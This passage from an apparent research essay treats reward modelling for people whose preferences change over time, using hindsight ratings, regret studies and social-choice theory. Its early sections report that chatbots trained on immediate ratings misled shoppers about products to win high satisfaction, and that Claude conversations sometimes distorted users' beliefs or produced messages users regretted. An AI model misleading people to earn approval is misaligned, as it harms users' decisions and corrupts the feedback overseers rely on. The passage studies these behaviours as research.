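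In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose that evaluators rate a conversation after seeing its consequences. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could harm people, so a language model simulates what the user would do and what would result, and evaluators see that instead. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating, because its claims about a product don't affect how the product turns out in the simulation.

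They first trained chatbots on ratings from a simulated evaluator. They scored utility as −1 if the user buys a product that lacks a required feature, 0 if the user buys nothing, and up to 1 if the user buys a suitable product cheaply. Satisfaction was also scored from −1 to 1. A version of Llama 2 trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 but a utility of −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18.

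They then tested two versions of Llama 3 on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios, with ten people per chatbot in each scenario. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

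| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterward (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The first ratings were almost identical, so they didn't reveal that one chatbot was misleading people. This is strong evidence for trusting hindsight when the later self has only learned a fact. But the researchers told participants what to want, and that requirement never changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether to trust a later self who also has different values.

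Their theory also assumes that the person's preferences never change. They prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal feedback as evaluators see more of the consequences, because rewards further in the future count for less. If each day counts 99% as much as the day before, an evaluator who sees the first 30 days of consequences misses up to 73% of the total weight, while one who sees a full year misses only 2.5%. More hindsight is always better in this theory only because preferences stay fixed.

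### Second thoughts about chatbot advice

There is much less evidence from everyday use. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people use a browser extension called BITE for two weeks. It prompted them to rate their chatbot conversations about subjects such as travel, shopping and homework. When they later opened an email that seemed related to a conversation, such as a booking confirmation, it prompted them to rate that conversation again.

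BITE captured 182 conversations and collected two trust ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 and fell in 32 of those. One participant had relied on ChatGPT to confidently tell colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy was no longer in force.

The drop in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045) and would not be significant after a standard correction for the five kinds of rating tested, which requires a p-value below 0.01. All the ratings came from eight people, and 69% of the captured conversations concerned homework. A related email doesn't show that someone acted on the advice. The study itself may have lowered some ratings, since one participant said the repeated questions made them more wary of flattering replies. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better judgment from changed expectations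 or hindsight bias, the tendency to believe afterward that an outcome was predictable.

### When people say they regret it

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for regret in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated how far the rest could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Where the risk was at least moderate, the second model looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user regretting an action or acting on a false belief. A model then summarized groups of similar cases.

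One summary covers about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, usually to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. Many regretted it immediately and felt that the message wasn't really theirs. Another covers about 50 cases in which people came to believe in things like elaborate conspiracies or coordinated surveillance. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most of them still held the belief and expressed no regret.

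Both outcomes were rare. The model found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations in the sample (about 270) and distorted beliefs in 0.048% (about 720).

The contrast between the two groups comes partly from the method. The model used expressions of regret as one sign of distorted actions, so regret was to be expected among them. The study can't show what share of people who send such messages regret it. It also examined each conversation separately, so it missed anyone who felt regret later and didn't return to say so. The false beliefs are more revealing, because people who don't know they are mistaken see nothing to regret. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with distorted beliefs received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, while those with distorted actions received a much lower share.

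A reward model can learn very little from a person's silence about a choice. Suppose that 30% of a person's choices are mistakes, and that they voice regret after 10% of their mistakes and 1% of their good choices. If they voice regret, the probability that the choice was a mistake rises to 81%. If they say nothing, it falls only from 30% to 28%. Asking whether they regret each choice would make a "no" more informative than silence, but it wouldn't help with someone who still holds a false belief.

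### A bad result or a bad decision?

People can also regret good decisions that happened to end badly. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew at the time.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, give an example in which a car can enter a tunnel that leads to a random exit. At one exit it hits a sheep, which costs 50 points. Suppose that entering the tunnel is worth 30 points on average, while driving around it is worth 20. Entering is the best decision, so its shortfall is 0 even if the car hits the sheep. But someone who compares the result with what the driver could expect at the start sees a loss of 80 points. In general,

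result compared with expectations = luck − shortfall

Luck is the difference between what happened and what the driver could expect from the chosen actions. It averages zero over many attempts, so one might hope that enough ratings would cancel it out. That works if ratings are proportional to gains and losses, but it fails if people only report whether they regret a choice. Consider these bets:

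| Bet | Average result | People who regret it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of winning $100, 80% chance of losing $10 | Gain of $12 | 80% |
| 95% chance of winning $10, 5% chance of losing $1,000 | Loss of $40.50 | 5% |

A reward model that minimized regret would recommend the second bet and warn against the first, and more data of the same kind would make it more confident in those recommendations. Simulated hindsight has the same weakness if each evaluator sees only one outcome. Showing evaluators several possible outcomes with their probabilities would help.

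### Guilt fades and missed pleasures don't

Regret also depends on when someone asks about it. Kivetz and Keinan (2006) argue in *Repenting Hyperopia* that guilt over indulgence fades with time, while the feeling of having missed out grows. They use "hyperopia", or farsightedness, to mean resisting pleasure too often.

In the working-paper version, Keinan and Kivetz describe asking 63 air travelers and park visitors to recall a choice between work and pleasure. They randomly assigned each person to recall choosing either work or pleasure, either in the past week or at least five years earlier. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

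| Rating | Past week | At least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Regret over choosing work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Regret over choosing pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Missing out, among those who chose work | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Guilt, among those who chose pleasure | 3.4 | 1.7 |

The groups were small, and each person's regret was measured only once. People also picked which events to recall. If someone still remembers choosing work five years later, it may be because they missed a friend's wedding, and a pleasure they still remember was probably a good one.

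In another study, the same researchers reduced this problem by asking everyone about winter break. They randomly assigned 69 students to think about either the break that had ended a week earlier or the one a year before. Students thinking about the recent break mostly wished they had studied, worked or saved more, while those thinking about the older one mostly wished they had traveled, spent or enjoyed themselves more. A group of 24 alumni looking back 40 years leaned even further toward wishing they had enjoyed themselves more.

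Keinan and Kivetz think the passage of time lets people see how their many small sacrifices have added up. That may be right, but people could also lose sight of what the sacrifices achieved. A student about to start a new term feels the consequences of not having studied, whereas an alumnus has long taken the degree for granted. The studies don't show which judgment is more accurate. Keinan and Kivetz also accept that people regret indulgences with severe consequences, such as years of smoking.

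What a reward model learns from regret can therefore depend on how long after the choice the person is asked. Guo and colleagues had people label regretted phone sessions at the end of the same day, when guilt may be close to its peak. If Alice's assistant asks about her burger the next afternoon, she may well say she regrets it. If it asks in five years, she might say she regrets having turned down dinner with friends to stick to her plan.

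### "I'll be glad I did it"

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, argues that later gladness can be reasonable and well informed without justifying the choice. She imagines a 14-year-old deciding whether to have a child now. If the girl does, she will be glad she did, because she will love that particular child. That gladness won't be mistaken, but she doesn't yet love the child when she decides, and her life would go much better if she waited.

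Harman contrasts this with her own choice between working on a paper and going to a movie. She expects to be glad if she works because working is already the better choice when she decides, and her gladness is a sign of that.

The girl would be glad whatever she did, so her gladness may not favor either option. Harman uses the case of Mary to argue that later gladness can also favor the worse option. Mary has four children and is barely making ends meet, and a fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. She would be glad either way, but more glad if she had the child, because love stirs stronger feelings than prudence. A reward model that compared her later ratings of the two lives would recommend the fifth child.

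The argument for hindsight works better for beliefs than for preferences. The truth stays the same, so it makes sense to defer to a later self who has better evidence about it. Reasonable preferences, however, can depend on whom a person loves and what they have lived through, and both change. Harman illustrates this with Derek Parfit's example of someone who could have a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday they would choose the less painful one. But if they wake on Sunday unable to remember whether they have had the operation, they will hope they had the more painful one on Saturday, because then it would be over. They haven't learned anything new about how much either operation hurts. A reward model trained on what they hope for on Sunday would schedule the more painful operation.

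Someone who thinks a good life is getting what you want can resist this conclusion. On that view, later gladness helps make a choice good, as well as being evidence that it was. The 14-year-old's future love for her child would then count in favor of having the child now, though the education she gave up might count for more. The question becomes how much weight to give a person's earlier and later preferences, rather than which are better evidence.

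Harman still thinks that gladness is usually a good reason to believe a choice was right. It isn't a good reason if it is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, comes from attachment to someone, or arises because one can't identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The last exception matters most for a long log, which contains no ratings from that other self. Someone who has spent two years with a new hobby and the friends they met through it may be unable to wish it all away, whether or not it suited them better than the alternatives.

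Harman leaves open whether regret can mislead in the same way, so that someone reasonably regrets the right choice. If attachment mostly leads people to approve of their past, regret that arises despite it is better evidence than gladness.

### How a reward model could use regret

Simulated hindsight avoids part of Harman's problem because evaluators see the consequences within minutes, before living with them has changed what they care about. They therefore rate the choice by their current values, but with information about the future. This works well for buying a television but badly for becoming a parent, because a description can't convey what parenthood is like.

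When a choice is hard to simulate, an assistant can ask the person about it afterward. If it asks only whether they regret the choice, the answer won't separate reasons for regret that a reward model should treat differently. The assistant could also ask what they have learned since, whether the decision made sense given what they knew at the time, and whether they now care about different things.

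| What the person says | Likely reason | What the reward model could do |
|---|---|---|
| "The television didn't have the resolution I was promised." | New information | Stop treating the purchase as evidence that they wanted that television |
| "It was worth the risk, but I was unlucky." | Luck | Keep the choice as evidence of what they wanted |
| "I don't care about picture quality anymore." | Changed values | Use the new preference from now on, and keep the purchase as evidence of the old one |
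| "I knew at the time that I'd regret it." | Temptation | Record a conflict between the plan and the choice |
| "I don't regret it." | A good choice, attachment or an unnoticed mistake | Change little |

People may misjudge why they regret a choice, but an assistant can sometimes check. If someone regrets a dish because it was too salty, the assistant can mention the salt the next time they are about to order it. If they order it anyway, missing information probably wasn't the reason for their regret.

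Careful wording may not be enough to stop people from judging by results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence which standard people used when comparing clips. Training people to follow a standard worked well in the original task, but people trained on one of the standards didn't apply it to a new task. Changing only the question had a significant effect in some settings but not in others.

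Asking about regret after different delays would help further separate the reasons for it. An assistant could ask about some choices once the main consequences are known and about others six months later, assigning choices at random so that the two groups are comparable. Regret caused by a false product claim should appear when the product arrives and then stay fairly level, while guilt should fade. Regret that keeps growing although the person has learned nothing new suggests that their values have changed, or that they increasingly feel they missed out. If the answers at the two delays are opposite and new information doesn't explain the difference, the reward model should store both judgments with their dates, because averaging them would hide the disagreement.

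The timing of the question also matters because asking about regret can change what people do. Keinan and Kivetz found that thinking about short-term regret led people to choose work and necessities, while thinking about long-term regret led them to choose leisure and luxuries. If an assistant asks Alice before dinner how she will feel tomorrow, it nudges her toward cooking, so it will learn more about what she wants by asking after she has eaten.

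## Can a person's time-slices be combined like voters?

A reward model can store a person's conflicting judgments with their dates, but an assistant that has to book one holiday still needs one answer. Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into a single decision, and it applies to one person if each time-slice counts as a voter. Fitting one model to pooled data, or giving older data less weight through a decay rate, already gives time-slices unequal votes.

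### A cycle over three seasons

Suppose that someone can spend a free evening reading (A), seeing friends (B) or exercising (C), and that their ranking changes with the season.

| Season | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Winter | A > B > C |
| Spring | B > C > A |
| Summer | C > A > B |

If each season has one vote, A beats B by two to one, B beats C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. No option beats both of the others. If an assistant compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, the option it leaves until last always wins. Giving the seasons unequal votes removes the cycle only if one season has at least half of them.

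A single reward can't represent this cycle, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If the log contains the same number of comparisons for each pair in each season, a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options the same reward. An engineer might conclude that the person doesn't care how they spend their evenings, even though the person had a clear favorite in every season.

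A person's preferences can form such cycles within a single day. In 1954, the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between pairs of hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Each partner was better than one of the others on two of the three qualities. Seventeen students gave circular preferences, which is also what majority voting would produce if each quality counted as one vote.

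### Do Arrow's conditions fit one person?

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about rules that turn several rankings into one. Applied to time-slices, his conditions are:

- *Universal domain.* The rule works whatever rankings the slices have.
- *Weak Pareto.* If every slice prefers A to B, the combined ranking puts A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The combined ranking of A and B depends only on how the slices rank A and B.
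- *No dictator.* No single slice gets its way on every pair of options regardless of what the others want.

With at least three options and two slices, no rule can meet all four conditions and always produce a complete ranking without cycles. Majority voting meets all four, but it sometimes produces cycles.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1991 that choosing for oneself is not inherently easier than choosing for a group, because someone with conflicting aims can face the same formal problem. But some of Arrow's conditions are harder to defend for one person than for an electorate.

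Universal domain is the easiest condition to relax. Binder, in *Plural Identities and Preference Formation* (2019), studies how a person might combine the rankings that go with different parts of their identity, and starts from universal domain partly because a procedure should work for people with different conflicts. A developer with millions of users has the same reason to want it. But many people's slices will never have the combination of rankings that causes a cycle. If the options are a mild, a medium and a hot curry, and every slice likes a curry less the further it is from its favorite, majority voting can't cycle. No slice ranks medium last, whereas in the seasonal example every option comes last once. Binder identifies a related condition, Value Overlap, under which majority rule also gives a ranking without cycles.

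The philosopher Susan Hurley raised a deeper objection in 1985. Arrow's framework holds the options fixed while the rankings vary, which makes little sense if the voters are values. If one act is kinder than another, their ranking by kindness can't reverse unless the acts themselves change. This objection is less convincing for time-slices, because the same run can appeal to someone in January and bore them in July.

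Pettigrew rejects independence for rules that use only rankings. If a slice ranks A first and B fifth, its preference for A over B is probably stronger than that of a slice that ranks A first and B second. The Borda count uses the options in between as evidence of how strong the preference is. Past and future selves don't submit rankings, so they can't exploit the Borda count by misreporting them, which is the usual complaint about it. But in a recommender, whoever decides which options to show could influence the winner, as when removing C changed the result at the start of the report.

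The ban on dictators excludes any rule that always follows present preferences. Pettigrew supports the ban because a person under such a rule could choose to abandon their current values only when doing so served those values.

### Averaging utilities instead of counting votes

Rankings omit most of what we want to know about strength of preference. The table adapts an example about voters from Pettigrew. Each cell contains the values of A and B, in that order.

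| Time-slice | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest | 10, 1 | 5, 4 |
| Middle | 4, 5 | 1, 10 |
| Latest | 7, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Average | 7, 3 | 4, 6 |

Ana's and Ben's slices rank the options the same way, so any rule that uses only rankings must give the same result for both people. But A has the higher average for Ana, while B has the higher average for Ben, whose middle slice strongly preferred B.

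Pettigrew therefore combines utilities, which are numbers that represent how much a slice values each outcome. On his theory, the value of an option *a* is

V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) Σ_i w_i U_i(a, s)

Here P(s | a) is the probability the person now assigns to state *s* if they choose *a*. U_i(a, s) is how much slice *i* values choosing *a* in that state, and w_i is the slice's weight. The weights add up to 1.

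The formula uses only present beliefs but includes past and future values. Pettigrew defends this by arguing that all of a person's slices want their beliefs to be true, so the present self can treat the other slices' beliefs as evidence. For example, someone who has just taken magic mushrooms may know that they will soon believe they are floating in outer space, but that is no reason to believe it now. He argues that values don't aim at a shared truth, so a slice can complain of unfairness if the present self ignores its values.

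This approach can violate even weak Pareto. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura would value the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and Noni the reverse. Each is 75% confident that it is the kind of film she likes, so each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going, compared with 0 from staying home. Both want to go, but the average of their utilities is −1 whichever film it is, so averaging favors staying home. Pettigrew thinks it is right to ignore their agreement, because it depends on their making opposite predictions about the film.

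Two slices of one person can agree in the same superficial way. Someone may have wanted to move to a town last year because they expected quiet, and want to move there now because they expect nightlife. This is a problem for rewards fitted to clicks, because a click on a film's title reflects both what the person likes and what they think the film is. If an engineer described *Washington* only by its title, both women would give it a utility of 1, and the average would favor going. Pettigrew acknowledges that his theory's recommendations can change with how finely one describes the possible outcomes.

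### Why average?

Pettigrew argues for averaging on the premise that a combined utility function should distort the slices' own utilities as little as possible. Suppose a person's January slice values A at 10 and B at 0, while the July slice values A at 0 and B at 10. If distance is the sum of squared differences, a proposal to value both at 8 is 2² + 8² = 68 away from each slice, while valuing both at 5 is only 50 away. In general, if a proposal isn't a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every slice, so no slice has a reason to prefer the proposal.

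A theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955 gives another argument for averaging. Suppose the slices have the same beliefs, and that each slice's ranking and the combined ranking all follow expected utility. If the combined ranking also matches the slices' rankings whenever they all agree, its utilities must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem does not apply to the film example because Maura and Noni have different beliefs.

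Neither argument determines the weights, and someone who cares about fairness between slices may reject averaging altogether. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to a person's younger self and 0 to their older self, while another is worth 4.5 to both. With equal weights, averaging favors the first plan by 5 to 4.5, although it leaves the older self with nothing. A defender of averaging can reply that people often accept such trades, for example when they study hard for a career they will enjoy later.

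### Is there one utility function to find?

If all the time-slices shared one underlying utility function, there would be nothing to average. Pettigrew accepts this for simple pleasures. Someone who enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays wants the same thing on both days, which is to enjoy what they eat. If they order on Monday for Friday, they should order chocolate.

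But Pettigrew thinks the idea fails for larger changes. In his example, Chinara is considering writing a novel. While writing, she would care greatly about having written one and little about the daily work, but once she finished, she would stop caring. If all that matters is whether she gets what she wants at the time, the novel is worthless, because she would never have a finished novel while wanting one. Pettigrew still finds it reasonable for her to write it, since she would be working toward something she values.

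Someone who believes in objective value could say that people's values change only because their beliefs about what is truly valuable change. The person could then use their current best estimate, as they do with other beliefs. Pettigrew agrees that some things are objectively worse than others. For example, the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But the proposal requires an objective answer to how much better one kind of life is than another, such as a life of self-direction than a life of conformity, and he finds that implausible.

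People could also ask which preferences they would prefer to have. Someone who loves reality television but wishes they loved Handel might give the wish priority. Pettigrew objects that such wishes often change along with the preferences they concern, and that a person could just as reasonably drop the wish and keep watching television. David Strohmaier suggests in a 2021 review that the book dismisses this approach too quickly, especially since these higher-order preferences return in a later chapter. Higher-order preferences do seem useful as one input, since a person's slices could disagree about television but all wish they watched less.

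### How much should past and future selves count?

Pettigrew compares the present self to someone who makes decisions for a group and will soon hand that power to a successor. In his view, future selves should have some weight because they live with the results, and past selves should too if the person owes them something for their sacrifices. But he thinks rationality leaves the exact weights largely open.

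Pettigrew uses an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit as a guide to reasonable weights. Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) compares a person's survival to a nation's. The ties between people and institutions in medieval England weakened by degrees, even though historians can give a date for its end. Similarly, memories, intentions and character traits connect the periods of a person's life more or less strongly. Parfit calls this connectedness, and suggests that where it is weak, a person may deserve less punishment for an old crime or be less bound by an old promise. On Pettigrew's view, a slice should usually get more weight the more it has in common with the present self.

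Connectedness has to include more than similarity of preferences. Otherwise the slices that disagree most would get almost no weight, leaving little to combine. Someone who has switched from jazz to techno still has most of the same memories, plans and friends, so on Parfit's broader measure last year's self would keep most of its weight. A religious conversion might reduce that weight much more. One could also argue that distant selves deserve more care, because if a person's self at 80 is almost a stranger, spending all of that self's money looks more like harming someone else than like imprudence.

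Counting past desires is harder to justify, because nobody is left to enjoy their fulfillment. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discusses someone who wanted for years to be a poet and then stopped wanting it. Few people think that this person now has a reason to write poems just because the earlier desire was strong and long-lasting. Pettigrew gives a similar example, Blandine, who longed for years to play in a band but now wants to study physics. On his view, her old wish would have some claim if she were now benefiting from her earlier self's sacrifices, for example by paying for her degree with money she had saved by going without things.

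Parfit also describes a case in which a past self seems to have a strong claim. A young Russian socialist expects to inherit vast estates and fears that he will lose his ideals. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent, then makes her promise never to consent. In middle age he asks her to release him. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that her husband can't release her on that young man's behalf. Unlike a smoker begging for a cigarette, the husband is thinking clearly. But much of the claim's apparent strength comes from the wife's promise and the peasants' interests. The poet's old desire is backed by no such promise or interests, which is probably why it seems so weak.

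Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that such flexible weights provide little guidance. In Burri's example, Fernando can irrevocably commit 10% of his future pension to charity. He wants to do so now, but knows that once retired he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Either choice can be right under the theory, depending on the weights. If his present self counts more because he is more connected to it, he should commit the money. But by the same reasoning Fernanda, who wants portraits now and would prefer charity later, should choose the portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable to give Fernanda's later self more weight because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can include that consideration, but also almost any other. Burri still recommends the book, doubting that any decision theory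 could offer much more practical help.

### The case for counting only the present

One way to avoid choosing weights is to count only present preferences. They are the only ones the person has at the moment of choice, and they can include concern for other times. Someone who saves for retirement out of concern for their older self is already giving that self weight. The philosopher Sarah Moss put this point to Pettigrew, who replies that people have two kinds of values. Local values are what someone cares about during one period, such as Aneri's moderate liking for conformity. Decision-making values are what they should act on once they have taken their other selves into account, and his theory describes how to derive these from local values.

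The distinction is reasonable, but behavior doesn't separate the two. If a person's choices in July already reflect concern for their December self, a reward fitted to those choices includes some of December's interests. An engineer who then averages in December's own reward counts those interests twice. For choices with no later consequences, such as which song to play now, there is little reason to count anyone but the present self. The other slices matter more when the choice will affect them.

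### When the choice decides who will judge it

Aneri is deciding whether to become a conservation officer or a police officer. If she joins the police, she expects to adopt her colleagues' taste for conformity. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) evaluates each option using the person's present self, past selves and only those future selves who would exist if the person chose that option. The table leaves out past selves and uses invented utilities.

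| Job | Value to Aneri now | Value to her later self in that job | Average, present weight 0.5 | Average, present weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Police officer | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7.2 |

Aneri should join the police only if her present self has less than a quarter of the weight. Her present values therefore slow a change of values but don't rule it out.

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, asks what is prudent for someone who knows they would regret either choice, such as a person who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they don't. He argues that only how a person feels about a life while leading it matters. Suppose the self who marries would value married life at 6 and single life at 8, while the self who stays single would value single life at 4 and married life at 5. Each self would prefer the other life, but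 Bykvist compares only the values they give their own lives, 6 and 4, so the person should marry.

Applied to Aneri's working years, the same principle favors the police by 8 to 7. Pettigrew objects to rules that ignore present values, because they would require a person to accept any transformation, however drastic, that left them slightly more satisfied. A defender can answer that Aneri's present self will soon be gone, while the police officer may have the job for 30 years. Both have a point, and giving present values a weight between 0 and 1 is a fair compromise, but these arguments don't determine the exact weight.

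There is also a practical obstacle, because choices reveal only differences in utility. Aneri's choices as a police officer could show that she values police work 5 points more than conservation, but not whether the values are 8 and 3 or 18 and 13. This wouldn't matter if her slices were the same whatever she chose, because adding 10 to one slice's utilities would raise every option's average equally. But the police officer exists only if Aneri joins the police, so adding 10 to that slice's utilities raises only the police average, from 6 to 11 with equal weights. A Bradley-Terry fit is therefore not enough to settle such a choice. The comparison also needs a common zero, such as an experience that every slice is indifferent to having or missing.

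### Comparing January's numbers with July's

Even when the slices are fixed, averaging their preferences requires a common unit. Arrow worked with rankings because he thought there was no such unit for comparing different people's preferences. Pettigrew believes comparisons are possible at least between the slices of one person, but rewards fitted to choices don't come in comparable units.

Fitted rewards measure preferences in units of choice noise. If the true difference in value between two options is *u*, and *s* measures how noisy the person's choices are, the fitted gap is *u*/*s*. With *u* = 1 and *s* = 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time. If they choose more carefully, so that *s* falls to 0.5, they pick it 88% of the time and the fitted gap doubles to 2. An average of fitted rewards would then give the careful period twice the influence, even though the person cares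 no more about the options than before.

An engineer might correct for this by rescaling each slice's rewards so that its least preferred option gets 0 and its favorite gets 1. Pettigrew discusses this as the zero-one rule. The table shows how rescaling can change the result.

| Option | January, fitted | July, fitted | Average | January, rescaled | July, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
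| A | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Averaging the fitted rewards puts A first. After rescaling, the compromise option B wins and A ties for last. Rescaling is right if the person chose more carelessly in July than in January but cared just as much about the choice, and wrong if they cared less.

Rescaling also makes the result depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose we add an option D with a fitted reward of 0 in January and −9 in July. July's rewards now range from −9 to 1, so its rescaled values for A, B and C become 0.9, 0.95 and 1. The averages are 0.95 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.5 for C, and A wins again. Arrow's independence condition rules out such reversals.

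A better approach is to find something the slices value about equally and use it as the unit. Pettigrew considers several methods of this kind. An assistant could ask how long the person would wait to get one option rather than another. Suppose they would wait up to 8 minutes in January to get A rather than C, and up to 10 minutes in July to get C rather than A. If B keeps its place between them, the values in minutes are as follows.

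| Option | January | July | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 5 |

B wins, and C moves ahead of A. A minute may be worth more to someone in a busy month, and money may be worth more before payday, so checking the result with more than one unit would be sensible. If the same option wins each time, the exact conversion rate doesn't matter.

### Where does one time-slice end?

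Suppose someone preferred A from January to June and B from July to December. If each half of the year gets one vote, A and B tie. If an analyst splits the first half into two quarters and leaves the second half whole, A wins by two votes to one, although nothing about the person has changed.

To prevent this, the weights of the parts must add up to the weight of the whole. Weighting slices by length meets this requirement, since two quarters last as long as one half. To account for connectedness as well, the analyst can weight each day and add up the days in each slice. Weighting by the number of choices also meets the requirement, which is why dividing up a log doesn't change a pooled fit. But it still favors the weeks with the most clicks, so weights can add up correctly and still be unfair.

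Rescaling can undo this protection if a slice contains a change of preferences. Suppose A is ahead by 4 in one month and B is ahead by 3 in the next. If the analyst rescales each month separately, A and B tie. If the analyst treats the two months as one slice, A leads by an average of 0.5, and rescaling turns that small lead into a full vote for A. The analyst should therefore divide the log where preferences change before rescaling.

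*Prudence and Perdurance* argues that the whole person, extended over a lifetime, isn't what makes choices, because people's beliefs and desires are massively inconsistent over that span. This is a philosophical reason to keep slices fairly short. But very short slices contain too few choices to reveal a stable preference, and they give votes to passing moods. Parfit thinks we have some choice about when to speak of a new self, as we do about when medieval England ended. An extra boundary within a stable period does no harm if the weights of the two resulting slices add up to the weight of the original.

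Boundaries and weights matter most when the slices alternate. Alice always values fast food at 6, but she values cooking at 7 when she plans ahead and at 5 when she is hungry. If her planning self and her hungry self get equal weight, the two dinners tie at 6. If they are weighted by time, and she is hungry for one of her 16 waking hours, cooking wins with an average of about 6.9. But she places all her orders while hungry, so weighting by choices counts only her hungry self, and fast food wins.

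## Why do combined time-slices change their plans?

Even after an engineer has chosen the weights, a combined ranking can put a plan first today and put abandoning it first when the time comes to carry it out. This can happen when a person's slices or motives discount the future at different rates, even if following any one of them alone would never lead to a change of plan.

Suppose a person has two motives that value the same things. The impatient one discounts exponentially with a factor of 0.5 per period, and the patient one with a factor of 0.9. Each is time-consistent by Strotz's theorem. The table shows the weight each puts on a reward, and their average.

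| Periods away | Impatient | Patient | Average | Average as a share of the previous period's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.427 | 81% |

By the average, 10 now is better than 13.5 next period, because 13.5 × 0.70 is 9.45. But 13.5 three periods from now is better than 10 two periods from now, by 5.76 to 5.3. When those two periods have passed, the person faces the first choice again and takes the 10, so they look present-biased even though neither motive is.

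The impatient motive supplies half of the weight on the present but only 15% of the weight three periods away, so choices about the distant future mostly follow the patient motive. Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that every weighted average of exponential discounters with the same tastes is present-biased if at least two discounters with positive weight have different discount factors. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t periods away is 1/(1 + t), the same hyperbolic function as in the gym example.

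### Other rules have the same problem

Jackson and Yariv's main theorem covers every rule for combining members' utilities into one utility function, including a rule that maximizes the utility of whichever member is worst off. The members can be people or one person's motives. Each discounts exponentially and evaluates the same stream, a sequence of one outcome per period. If their discount factors all differ, no smooth rule can be Pareto-efficient, non-dictatorial and time-consistent. Pareto efficiency means respecting unanimous preferences, as in Arrow's theorem. Time consistency here means that the ranking of two streams stays the same if both start a period later, or if an outcome they share in some period is replaced by the same new outcome in both.

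The proof starts from a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a time-consistent combination must discount exponentially, with a single factor. Suppose we choose 0.7 for the two motives above. Now consider a change that adds 48 to the present, takes 140 from the next period and adds 100 to the period after that. With a discount factor of x, the change is worth

48 − 140x + 100x²

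This equals 3 if x is 0.5 or 0.9, but −1 if x is 0.7. The change is better according to both motives but worse according to their combination, which violates Pareto efficiency.

Jackson and Yariv show how to find such a change whenever the combined factor differs from every member's. An efficient and consistent combination must therefore use one member's factor and, by a similar argument, that member's tastes too. With only two periods, the formula would be a straight line, which can't be positive at 0.5 and 0.9 but negative in between. Different discount factors therefore cause this kind of conflict only when a choice involves at least three periods.

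Majority voting has the same problem. The member with the middle discount factor doesn't decide every vote. The example in the table, adapted from Jackson and Yariv, has three members with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Stream | Value at 0 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The second stream beats the first by two votes to one, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. The three members like the same things and differ only in patience, but their votes form a cycle like the one over reading, friends and exercise.

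### People acting as planners

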